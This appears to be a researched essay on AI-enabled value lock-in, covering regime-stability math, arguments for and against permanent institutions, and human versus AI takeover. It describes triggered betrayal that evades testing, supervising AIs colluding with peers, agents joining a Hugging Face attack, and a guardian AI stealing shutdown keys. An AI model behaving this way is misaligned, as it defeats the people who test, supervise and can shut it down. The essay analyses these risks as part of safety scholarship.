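
If a regime has a constant yearly chance *h* of ending, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Its half-life, the time it has an even chance of lasting, is about 0.693/*h* years. A 1% yearly chance gives a half-life of 69 years. For a half-life of a million years, the yearly chance has to be about 0.00007%, the one in 1.4 million mentioned earlier.

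To last a million years, a regime has to reduce every cause of collapse almost to zero, including any that nobody has thought of. Suppose that foreign enemies, insiders, ageing and popular revolt each bring a 1% yearly risk of collapse, which gives the regime a half-life of 17 years. Eliminating three of them completely raises its half-life only to 69 years.

Assuming a constant risk of collapse may underestimate how long a ruler could last, however. Forethought points out that an institution needn't be perfectly stable at the start. It could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for centuries. If its yearly risk of collapse started at 1% and halved every 20 years, it would have about a 67% chance of never collapsing. It could also put off deciding exactly which values to make permanent, so there might be no single moment at which anyone could see a lock-in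 happening.

Rulers might begin this process just to protect themselves. If wars and coups became ten times as frequent, matching the speed-up that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects in technology, a government with a 1% yearly risk of falling would face a risk of nearly 10%, and its half-life would drop from 69 years to seven. To be as secure as before, its leaders would have to cut the chance of it falling to any one war or coup to a tenth of what it was. Forethought suggests that once they had paid for the necessary systems, they might be able to add a great deal of stability at little extra expense. Politics probably wouldn't speed up as much as technology, but even a doubling would give leaders a reason to seek more security.

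### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue roughly as follows:

1. AGI makes it possible to store detailed values without losing any information.
2. People can build AI systems that reliably act on the stored values.
3. An institution run by such systems can prevent its aims from drifting.
4. It can survive natural disasters.
5. If it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, it can stop anyone from overthrowing it.
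6. Therefore it could last for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

This argument is only about what is feasible, not about whether anyone will build such an institution or whether doing so would be a mistake.

### Storing minds and correcting errors

Writing preserves only part of what its authors thought. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it what they would think about cloning. A future institution could store whole minds and question them. These might be emulations, which are working copies of human brains in software, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. An institution whose founders told it to preserve democracy could ask such a mind whether a new voting system counts as democratic.

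Computers sometimes fail, so the institution would keep several copies of each mind and restore any copy that differed from the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the institution repairs failed copies at the end of every year. With three copies, the majority fails only if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

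Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly thirty times less likely.

| Copies | Yearly chance that most of them fail | Half-life of the stored values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million years |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 57 million years |

Real error-correcting codes are more efficient than repeating the whole message. The institution could also protect calculations by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A longer calculation would need only slightly more hardware per step to keep the same error rate. These methods require information in discrete units, such as the ones and zeros that nearly all AI systems already use.

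The half-life of 2 million years for seven copies also depends on the copies failing independently. A meteor that destroys a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so Forethought recommends storing copies in many different places. Distance doesn't help against a flaw in software that all the copies run. If such a flaw had a one in 10,000 chance each year of ruining every copy, the half-life would fall to about 6,900 years, and adding more copies would hardly change it. Different hardware and independently written programs would reduce this risk, although their designers might still make the same mistake.

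### Building AI that acts on the stored values

An institution could use emulated people to carry out its founders' wishes, but each copy would care about its own happiness, so the copies might come into conflict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore expect an institution would do better with newly designed AI systems. Nobody knows how to align such systems reliably, but Forethought argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI developers do today.

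The institution could run on human-level AI, so it wouldn't have to control a superintelligence. It could use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid everyone else from building faster, unaligned competitors. An approximate version of the founders' aims might also be good enough. For example, an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction needn't decide every borderline case as its designers would have, as long as it stops all the obvious violations.

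Only an institution that is already dominant has the advantage of being able to work slowly. A group still racing its rivals may have to win with AI systems it doesn't understand, then rely on them to help build better ones. If those systems are misaligned, Forethought thinks the most likely result is rule by misaligned AI, not a return to ordinary human politics. Such an authority might also be permanent, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

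### Preventing drift

Error correction protects an AI from accidents, but it can't stop an AI that is working perfectly from changing its aims because of something it learns. People's values change when they starve, grow old, face pressure from others or hear new arguments. Designers could make an AI immune to most of these influences, but it would still have to learn to act in a changing world. Its goals would also depend on concepts whose meaning could shift. For example, an AI designed to protect humans might have to decide whether an emulated brain is a human.

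One remedy for drift is to restart systems often from an early, well-tested state. When a difficult question came up, the institution could load the stored original, as in MacAskill's example of an AGI that enforces a constitution. It could then tell the original only what it needed to know and ask for a judgment. That version would have had no time to drift, but its answer might depend on how somebody had summarised centuries of history for it. The institution could therefore brief several copies differently, present the arguments to them in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions. An answer that depended on the order would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

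The institution could also use supervision for work that takes too long for frequent resets. A research system might spend months on a new design, while copies with much less exposure to the subject reviewed each step for approval. The copies would only need to prevent disastrous actions, so they wouldn't have to understand everything the research system did. For routine decisions, many systems with slightly different experience could vote.

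When similar systems vote, their random errors tend to cancel out, but an error that most of them are prone to becomes more likely to decide the result. Suppose a new argument has a 60% chance of persuading any one system to abandon the founders' values. If 101 systems consider it independently, it has about a 98% chance of persuading a majority. Supervision by similar systems has a related weakness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in partly because they were inclined to help their peers, and supervisors with the same inclination might not report what they saw. Forethought's supervisors would undergo far more testing than those agents did, but the testing might only reveal some of these inclinations rather than remove them.

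An AI could behave well in every simulation and betray the institution only when it received a signal that the testers couldn't produce. The signal could be, for example, the two prime factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check by multiplication. Forethought suggests closely supervising any system that receives such an input, and developing tools that read an AI's internal calculations. It thinks it is more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could develop AGI transparent enough for these tools to work.

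If all of this failed, the institution could avoid the ideas that caused trouble. It could train simple AI systems to recognise dangerous arguments and keep them from the other AI systems, or it could ban philosophy altogether. At the extreme, it could stop technological and social change, so that its original instructions always covered whatever happened. This would be a terrible way to run a civilisation, but it would make a stable one easier to build. Stopping technological change could also limit how long the society lasts, because it might not be able to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

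### Natural disasters and enemies

Forethought cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because diseases wouldn't affect it directly and it could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked sunlight for several years. It could also keep copies of everything it needed in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster could destroy it.

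Earth will probably become uninhabitable for plants and animals within one or two billion years. The institution could survive by moving to a few nearby stars. If it spread much further, its settlements might develop different customs, but each could carry an error-corrected copy of the same values and a pre-agreed procedure for settling disputes.

Human enemies would have few options against an institution that was already dominant. They couldn't harm it by refusing to work, because AI would do all the essential work, and it could probably watch them closely enough to catch any serious plot. The main outside threat would be alien civilisations, which might be just as powerful, but the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman favour suggest that humanity won't encounter any for billions of years.

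### How confident its authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but they are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but admit they can't rule out every possible source of drift. This gap is considerable because, over a million years, an institution will probably encounter every source of drift that exists.

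They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. Leaving aside the danger of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last for a trillion years, and they say the arguments justify a probability of at least 20%.

Their main doubt about the institution's control of other people is that a worldwide cyberattack could break it. The features that would make the institution stable would add to this danger. If every office ran the same tested AI, an attacker who found a flaw in one copy could use it against all of them. The institution could keep some systems disconnected and use several different designs, but it would then have more systems to align, and the disconnected offices would be harder to supervise.

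### Splits among the rulers

A permanent institution would need founders who agreed on what to make permanent. If they split into factions, AI that perfectly obeys its owners would obey each faction. Suppose ten leaders share control, and each pair has a 0.1% chance every year of a quarrel that destroys the arrangement. With 45 pairs, the yearly risk is about 4.4%, so the arrangement has an even chance of collapsing within about 15 years. If the leaders stopped ageing, their quarrels could build up for centuries.

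A group that rules together could give its power to AI systems built to enforce a compromise among its members. If this succeeded, their later quarrels would no longer matter, because none of them would have any power. The group would have to do this while its members still agreed, and each member would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the AI. Forethought thinks such systems could help even rival countries trust one another, because neither side could break the agreement later.

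### Competition and decay

Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his case that this may be the most important century in history. He thinks advanced technology could largely eliminate ageing, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change, but he is less sure that it could eliminate military competition. Hanson, criticising an earlier version of the argument, pointed out that states run by digital minds could still attack one another.

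Hanson has also described a future in which settlers spread through space, compete and change through selection, so no founder's values are sure to survive. Karnofsky replies that competition could also have a predictable result, because the most ambitious and hard-working minds would come to fill most of the galaxy. That would be a kind of lock-in, but there would be no authority to overthrow. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that one institution is dominant before the competition starts, so Hanson's objection mainly affects how likely premise 5 is to apply.

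In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson raises a different objection, which applies even to an institution without rivals. Some kinds of large systems tend to decay and die, and he thinks global governance could make the whole world decay faster. Old software, for example, decays as programmers add one patch after another until nobody understands the program, even though every copy is perfect. Error correction would preserve the mistakes in the program along with everything else.

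An institution could reset itself to an earlier and simpler version. That version might not suit a world that had since changed, but it might not need to suit it very well. Badly run companies and states usually fail because better ones replace them, and a dominant institution could forbid replacements. It could decay and still last, as long as it could defend itself. Decay would also be a worrying way for a world government to end, since everybody would depend on the failing system.

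In the later *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a world government that is competent but has bad values. He had been considering futarchy, a form of government in which people choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. A world government run this way and tied to widely shared sacred goals might prevent civilisation from collapsing, but it would pursue a badly chosen goal just as effectively. His earlier doubts about stability therefore apply best to governments like today's, and much less to institutions designed to avoid their faults.

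### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

An institution might keep its power but lose its founders' values through honest thought. If there are moral facts that any careful thinker would eventually discover, institutions with very different aims might all reach the same conclusions. They might also converge if it were rational to cooperate with similar thinkers in distant parts of the universe, because they would all have reason to adopt the same compromise. Forethought accepts that in either case its claim about preserving a wide variety of values would be false for any institution that takes philosophy seriously.

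The claim would still be true for institutions that refuse to reflect, and a ruler who cared only about keeping his present values would have good reason to refuse. Convergence would therefore protect least against the most dogmatic authorities. It also isn't clear that an AI would change its aims after discovering a moral truth, because it could understand an argument without caring about it.

### Whether lock-in is only a matter of time

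Even if nobody wants a permanent institution now, any later generation might, and a society that accepts one might never get another chance to reject it. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% within 1,000 years and more than 99% within 5,000.

But the chance needn't stay fixed. If it is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves in every century after that, perhaps because people get better at dividing power, the probability that society ever enters such a state never exceeds about 18%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if stable states which are fairly likely today became very unlikely for ever, this would suggest that some minimal stabilisation had already happened. For example, a world that had permanently ruled out tyranny would have stabilised at least that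 one feature of its future.

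## When lasting commitments are harmful and when they protect

Few people would object if tyranny became permanently impossible, but permanence does harm when it preserves a mistake. The harm from lock-in therefore depends on how likely we are to be wrong and whether anyone could still correct us.

### The case against locking in our values

MacAskill's argument in chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future* runs roughly like this:

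1. People in the past were confident of values that we now find appalling.
2. We have no good reason to think we are the first generation free of such errors.
3. Locking in our values would stop later generations from correcting our errors.
4. Therefore we should avoid lock-in and stay able to learn.

Slavery is the main example for premise 1. Most large societies practised it, and for thousands of years hardly anyone condemned it outright. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), MacAskill sees the campaign against slavery that began in the late eighteenth century as one of the most important changes of values in history. He thinks it might never have happened without a few activists, such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay. A world authority that had fixed the values that prevailed in 1700 would have preserved slavery.

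In March 1861, the United States Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have entrenched slavery by barring any later amendment from letting Congress interfere with it in the states. Only a few states ratified the amendment before the Civil War made it irrelevant, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

Premise 2 can hold even if most of our values are right. If we hold ten major moral convictions, and each has an independent 10% chance of being badly mistaken, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. In the review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein calls MacAskill's book at its best "an exercise in not knowing", because future people will probably have better judgment than we do.

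But later generations might also be worse. If abolition depended on a few activists, moral progress isn't automatic, and a society open to good arguments is also open to bad ones. Suppose that in each century a society corrects 30% of its mistaken convictions and abandons 5% of its sound ones. Whatever it starts with, about 86% of its convictions will eventually be sound. If 90% are sound today, it would do better to freeze them all. If it abandons only 1% of its sound convictions per century, the eventual figure rises to 97%, and freezing them at 90% would be a mistake.

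Nobody knows these rates, and slaveholders would have rated their own convictions highly. MacAskill's conclusion holds despite this uncertainty because a society that waits can still freeze its values later, but it can't undo the freeze. Waiting has a downside only if there is a real danger that someone with worse values will freeze theirs first.

*What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that recent moral progress came only after the rise of institutions such as free speech, free markets and religious tolerance. That is some evidence that these institutions help a society learn, though they don't make it learn quickly. Britain had a fairly free press and busy markets throughout the eighteenth century, when it was one of the largest slave traders in the world.

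### What might deserve permanence

The same reasoning supports making a few convictions permanent. If we are 99.9% sure that nobody should own another person, we have very little to gain from leaving the question open and a lot to lose if a later society gets it wrong. Forethought suggests it might be good to permanently enshrine some basic human rights. A ban on weapons that could end civilisation is another candidate, because it must never fail.

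Governments have rarely gone that far, even with weapons they all claim to abhor. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no expiry date, but a state can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The drafters needed that clause to get governments to sign. Such clauses also protect against bad drafting. A permanent ban on nuclear explosions, for example, might stop people from deflecting an asteroid.

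Making a rule permanent also means making its enforcer permanent. A right not to be enslaved needs courts with authority over every employer, and a weapons ban needs something like the pandemic agency. People who are certain the rule is right may still have good reason to doubt its enforcer.

### Locking in openness

Preventing bad lock-in may require locking something in. A society that stays completely open could vote to end its openness, or fail to stop someone from ending it by force. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, and A Happier World presents it to a general audience in a video based on his book.

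Forethought proposes an institution that resists all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This removes most of the paradox, because the rule for making changes is fixed while nearly everything else remains open. Suppose the agency in the pandemic story has a charter that only a worldwide vote can amend. Neither its directors nor an invading army could change the charter, but voters could abolish the agency next year.

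The remaining part of the paradox is whether people may vote to stop voting. If they may, openness isn't locked in. Suppose there is a vote every ten years, and each has a 1% chance of abolishing all later ones. Voting then has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. If abolition needs two votes in a row, and the votes are independent, the figure is about 70,000 years. In practice they wouldn't be independent, since whatever frightened people into the first vote might still frighten them ten years later. If people may not vote to stop voting, they give up only the power to take voting away from everyone after them, which seems a small loss.

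A bigger problem is that someone can keep the rule but make it meaningless, as in Hadshar's story of elections that continue but stop mattering. If AI systems count as voters, whoever can copy them can win any election. The charter therefore has to protect the conditions for a real vote, including free speech and a fixed way of deciding who counts as a voter. Each protection adds to what voters can't change, and somebody has to interpret it when circumstances change.

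MacAskill writes that if lock-in is unavoidable, we should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", but that removing the risk would be better. One advantage is that people would no longer skimp on safety or resort to force in a race to lock in their own values before their rivals do. This works only if they believe the risk is gone, so they would need a way to check.

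In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) says he thinks this passage treats MacAskill's own movement as humanity's legislator, and objects that neither living nor future people have authorised it to act as one. He also says that real moral pluralism means tolerating people whose views are closed-minded and averse to moral risk, and that they will resist if they feel ignored. This second point is a good reason not to lock in open-mindedness as a virtue. It applies less to a rule about voting, because a closed-minded sect can live under such a rule without changing its beliefs. The rule still isn't neutral, because people who believe that their god's law should bind everyone for ever would lose something they care about.

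Schliesser argues in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that anyone who values cultural change should study the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. In his view, MacAskill neglects these institutions and assumes that technology determines lock-in. Several independent societies could protect openness better than one charter, because a mistake in one wouldn't bind the rest. But those societies would have to keep the peace without an authority above them.

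### Whether it matters who rules

The outcome of a takeover may depend on whether a person or an AI takes over. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking an AI would be less bad, though he labels the piece a rough research note. He first argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely. He therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

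But the average person and the average AI don't take over the world. Davidson explains that we have to compare those that would, and this could reverse the result because AI values are harder to predict. Suppose we score values so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and only those scoring below −1 would seize power. That is 16% of each group, but the humans among them average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.1, so the AI rulers would have worse values even though AI systems score better on average.

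Davidson then doubts that bad goals are the main reason for seizing power. An AI with good goals might take over because it lacks respect for law and for people's freedom. Its takeover would show that developers failed to teach it restraint, but not necessarily kindness. Among humans, he expects those who take over to be much more likely than others to be narcissists or psychopaths. Humans are also more likely than AIs to be vengeful or sadistic, and to make enormous mistakes through incompetence.

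His main reservation is that if developers train future systems mostly on automated tasks, the training will reward traits such as making steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't need. An AI with those drives might use the future for something of almost no value to humans. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pressed this point. One added that an AI is much more likely than a human to cause extinction, since almost no competent human wants that, and argued that things might still improve as long as people survive. Someone else replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this, and that a dictator who could replace people with more agreeable AI companions might do so.

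Davidson's optimism relied on how kind AI systems seemed in early 2025. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway, which is some evidence against judging an AI's restraint by how kind it seems. A contributor to the forum thread *A question I was thinking about the other evening* worries that a kind AI might hold humanity to the morality of the twenty-first century, which is the error MacAskill wants to avoid.

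Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) is more optimistic about human rulers. His comparison is different from Davidson's, because he asks whether one person or many people should control superintelligent AI that obeys orders. His argument for one person, or a very small group, is roughly this:

1. Most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm.
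2. Rulers have mostly been cruel because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or had bad information.
3. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems.
4. Such a ruler could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and would probably become a better person over time.
5. If many people had AI that could invent weapons and build better AI, the most vicious of them might strike first.
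6. Therefore concentrating control may be safer than distributing it.

As an example of bad information, Herd cites a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production. The chief slaughtered so many animals that later production collapsed, and then he killed himself. If one powerful person gains control, Herd puts the chance of good or very good long-term results at 90 to 99%, and the chance of truly horrible ones at 1 to 10%. He would still prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

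A critic in the comments called this wishful thinking. The critic argued that ordinary evil consists of hurting people for a small profit or pleasure, so powerful people can't be defended on the grounds that they rarely tortured anyone for its own sake. Herd answered that profit would no longer motivate someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else. That answer addresses greed, but not a ruler who wants to be worshipped or to impose a religion, because no amount of wealth satisfies those wishes.

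King Leopold II, whom Herd mentions as a case of greed, is also a counterexample to premise 2. Leopold was a fairly ordinary constitutional monarch in Belgium, while his private regime in the Congo brought forced labour, mutilation and mass death. He was equally greedy in both countries, but in Belgium a parliament restrained him. Premise 3 has a weakness too. A ruler who dislikes criticism can order his AI to flatter him, so he would get honest advice only as long as he wanted it.

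Even if Herd's probabilities are right, his conclusion depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. With a 95% chance of a good result and a 5% chance of a horrible one, the gamble has an expected value of zero if the horrible result is 19 times as bad as the other is good. Rule by a sadist who could never be removed, and who could make people suffer for as long as he liked, might well be that bad.

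Davidson expects takeover to favour much worse people than Herd does, which is probably their most important disagreement. Herd thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average, but anyone willing to seize the whole world is unusual even among them. Who rules therefore matters a great deal. It would matter much less if people could remove the ruler, but they can't in either author's scenario.

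### Lock-in without a ruler

Values could also become locked in without anyone trying to impose them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that chatbots and their users could form an echo chamber. Language models learn people's opinions from data and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. The next models then learn from those users.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes a noisy measurement at every step. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. Everyone wrongly treats what they hear as independent evidence, although the AI is partly repeating their own views. The group almost certainly fails to settle on the truth if

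(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and almost certainly reaches it if the product is lower. The product measures how much an opinion grows on a round trip from people to the AI and back. If it is 1.1, then after 50 round trips the echo of an early measurement counts about 117 times as much as the measurement itself, and new evidence can't compete. If it is 0.9, the echo has almost disappeared.

A group of 100 people goes wrong if both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but they acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. If the AI averaged its users' opinions, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people.

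They next simulated the process with 100 agents run by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents took their starting opinions from Reddit debates on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted a supposed expert, which was the same model summarising the agents' own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In the debate about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 over 200 rounds. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the simulated people were language models told how far to trust the expert, and they received no new evidence.

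The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed messages that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

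The diversity of these concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4, but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The stronger result is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, although some other measures gave unclear results for one of the switches. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend at a switch suggests that the switch caused it. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis showed a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

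Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have changed what they asked because the new version was good at different things. The topics people raise with a chatbot also aren't the same as their beliefs, and a year of messages can't show that a belief has become permanent.

If the hypothesis is right, the usual protections against tyranny don't help, because there is nobody to vote out. Even a free vote under a perfect charter would do little good if every voter had absorbed the same mistake. Remedies would have to weaken the feedback loop between models and people. Developers could discount feedback that their own models had influenced, and people could consult several models trained on different data.

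### Safeguards

The American Constitution of 1787 contained a harmful commitment that ended because it had an expiry date. Article V protected the import of slaves from any amendment before 1808. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. A commenter on Davidson's argument proposes a similar limit for a "guardian" AI, which would serve as a branch of a world government for a fixed term, after which people could replace or abolish it. When the commenter asked Claude about this, it described itself as a temporary guardian who would work to become unnecessary, but that is easy for a system to say before it has any power.

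An expiry date protects people only if the guardian can't ignore it. Designers could make the machines stop unless humans issue a new cryptographic key each year, so the guardian would need people's help to continue. But a capable guardian might steal the keys or persuade whoever holds them. A war could also prevent people from renewing the keys just when they needed protection.

Several people could hold separate keys, so that nobody can command the AI alone. Suppose there are seven keyholders, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If using force requires five keys, the chance that corrupt keyholders can order it is about one in 5,700. If switching the system off also requires five, three corrupt keyholders can block a shutdown, and the chance of having at least three is 2.6%. Letting any two keyholders switch it off almost eliminates this danger, but creates a 15% chance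 that corrupt keyholders could disable protection everyone relies on. No number of keys removes both risks, but for an authority that might become permanent, it seems better to make shutdown easy.

The same commenter suggests avoiding a central authority by having people's AI systems inspect one another's computers for weapons work and report only what breaks agreed limits. This protects privacy better than a world police force would, but it misses anyone who stays out or hides a second computer.

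Independent inspectors can look for hidden loyalties in an AI system before a government or army relies on it. If one audit has an 80% chance of finding such a loyalty, three independent audits would all miss it less than 1% of the time, but three that used the same method might all miss it 20% of the time. A system that recognises tests could fool every audit, and a clean report on one version is weak evidence about the next.

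Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. It says that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and that an AI's refusal should act as a check, as a soldier's can. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is acting openly and gaining power through a fair process, and whether that power remains subject to courts and elections.

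The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, were less direct. They ruled out using models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic life. They also told models not to pursue self-preservation or the accumulation of resources as goals of their own.

Such rules are hard to apply in a real constitutional crisis, because both sides claim to be legitimate and the model may have only one side's account. Plotters could also split their plan into tasks that each look harmless. Anthropic says its constitution for Claude doesn't cover some of its specialised models. A company can also rewrite its rules, and a thief can retrain a stolen model. Governments can pressure companies too. In 2026, the US government demanded that Anthropic drop restrictions on official uses of Claude. Even if four of the five best models refuse to help with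 a coup, the plotters could still use the fifth.
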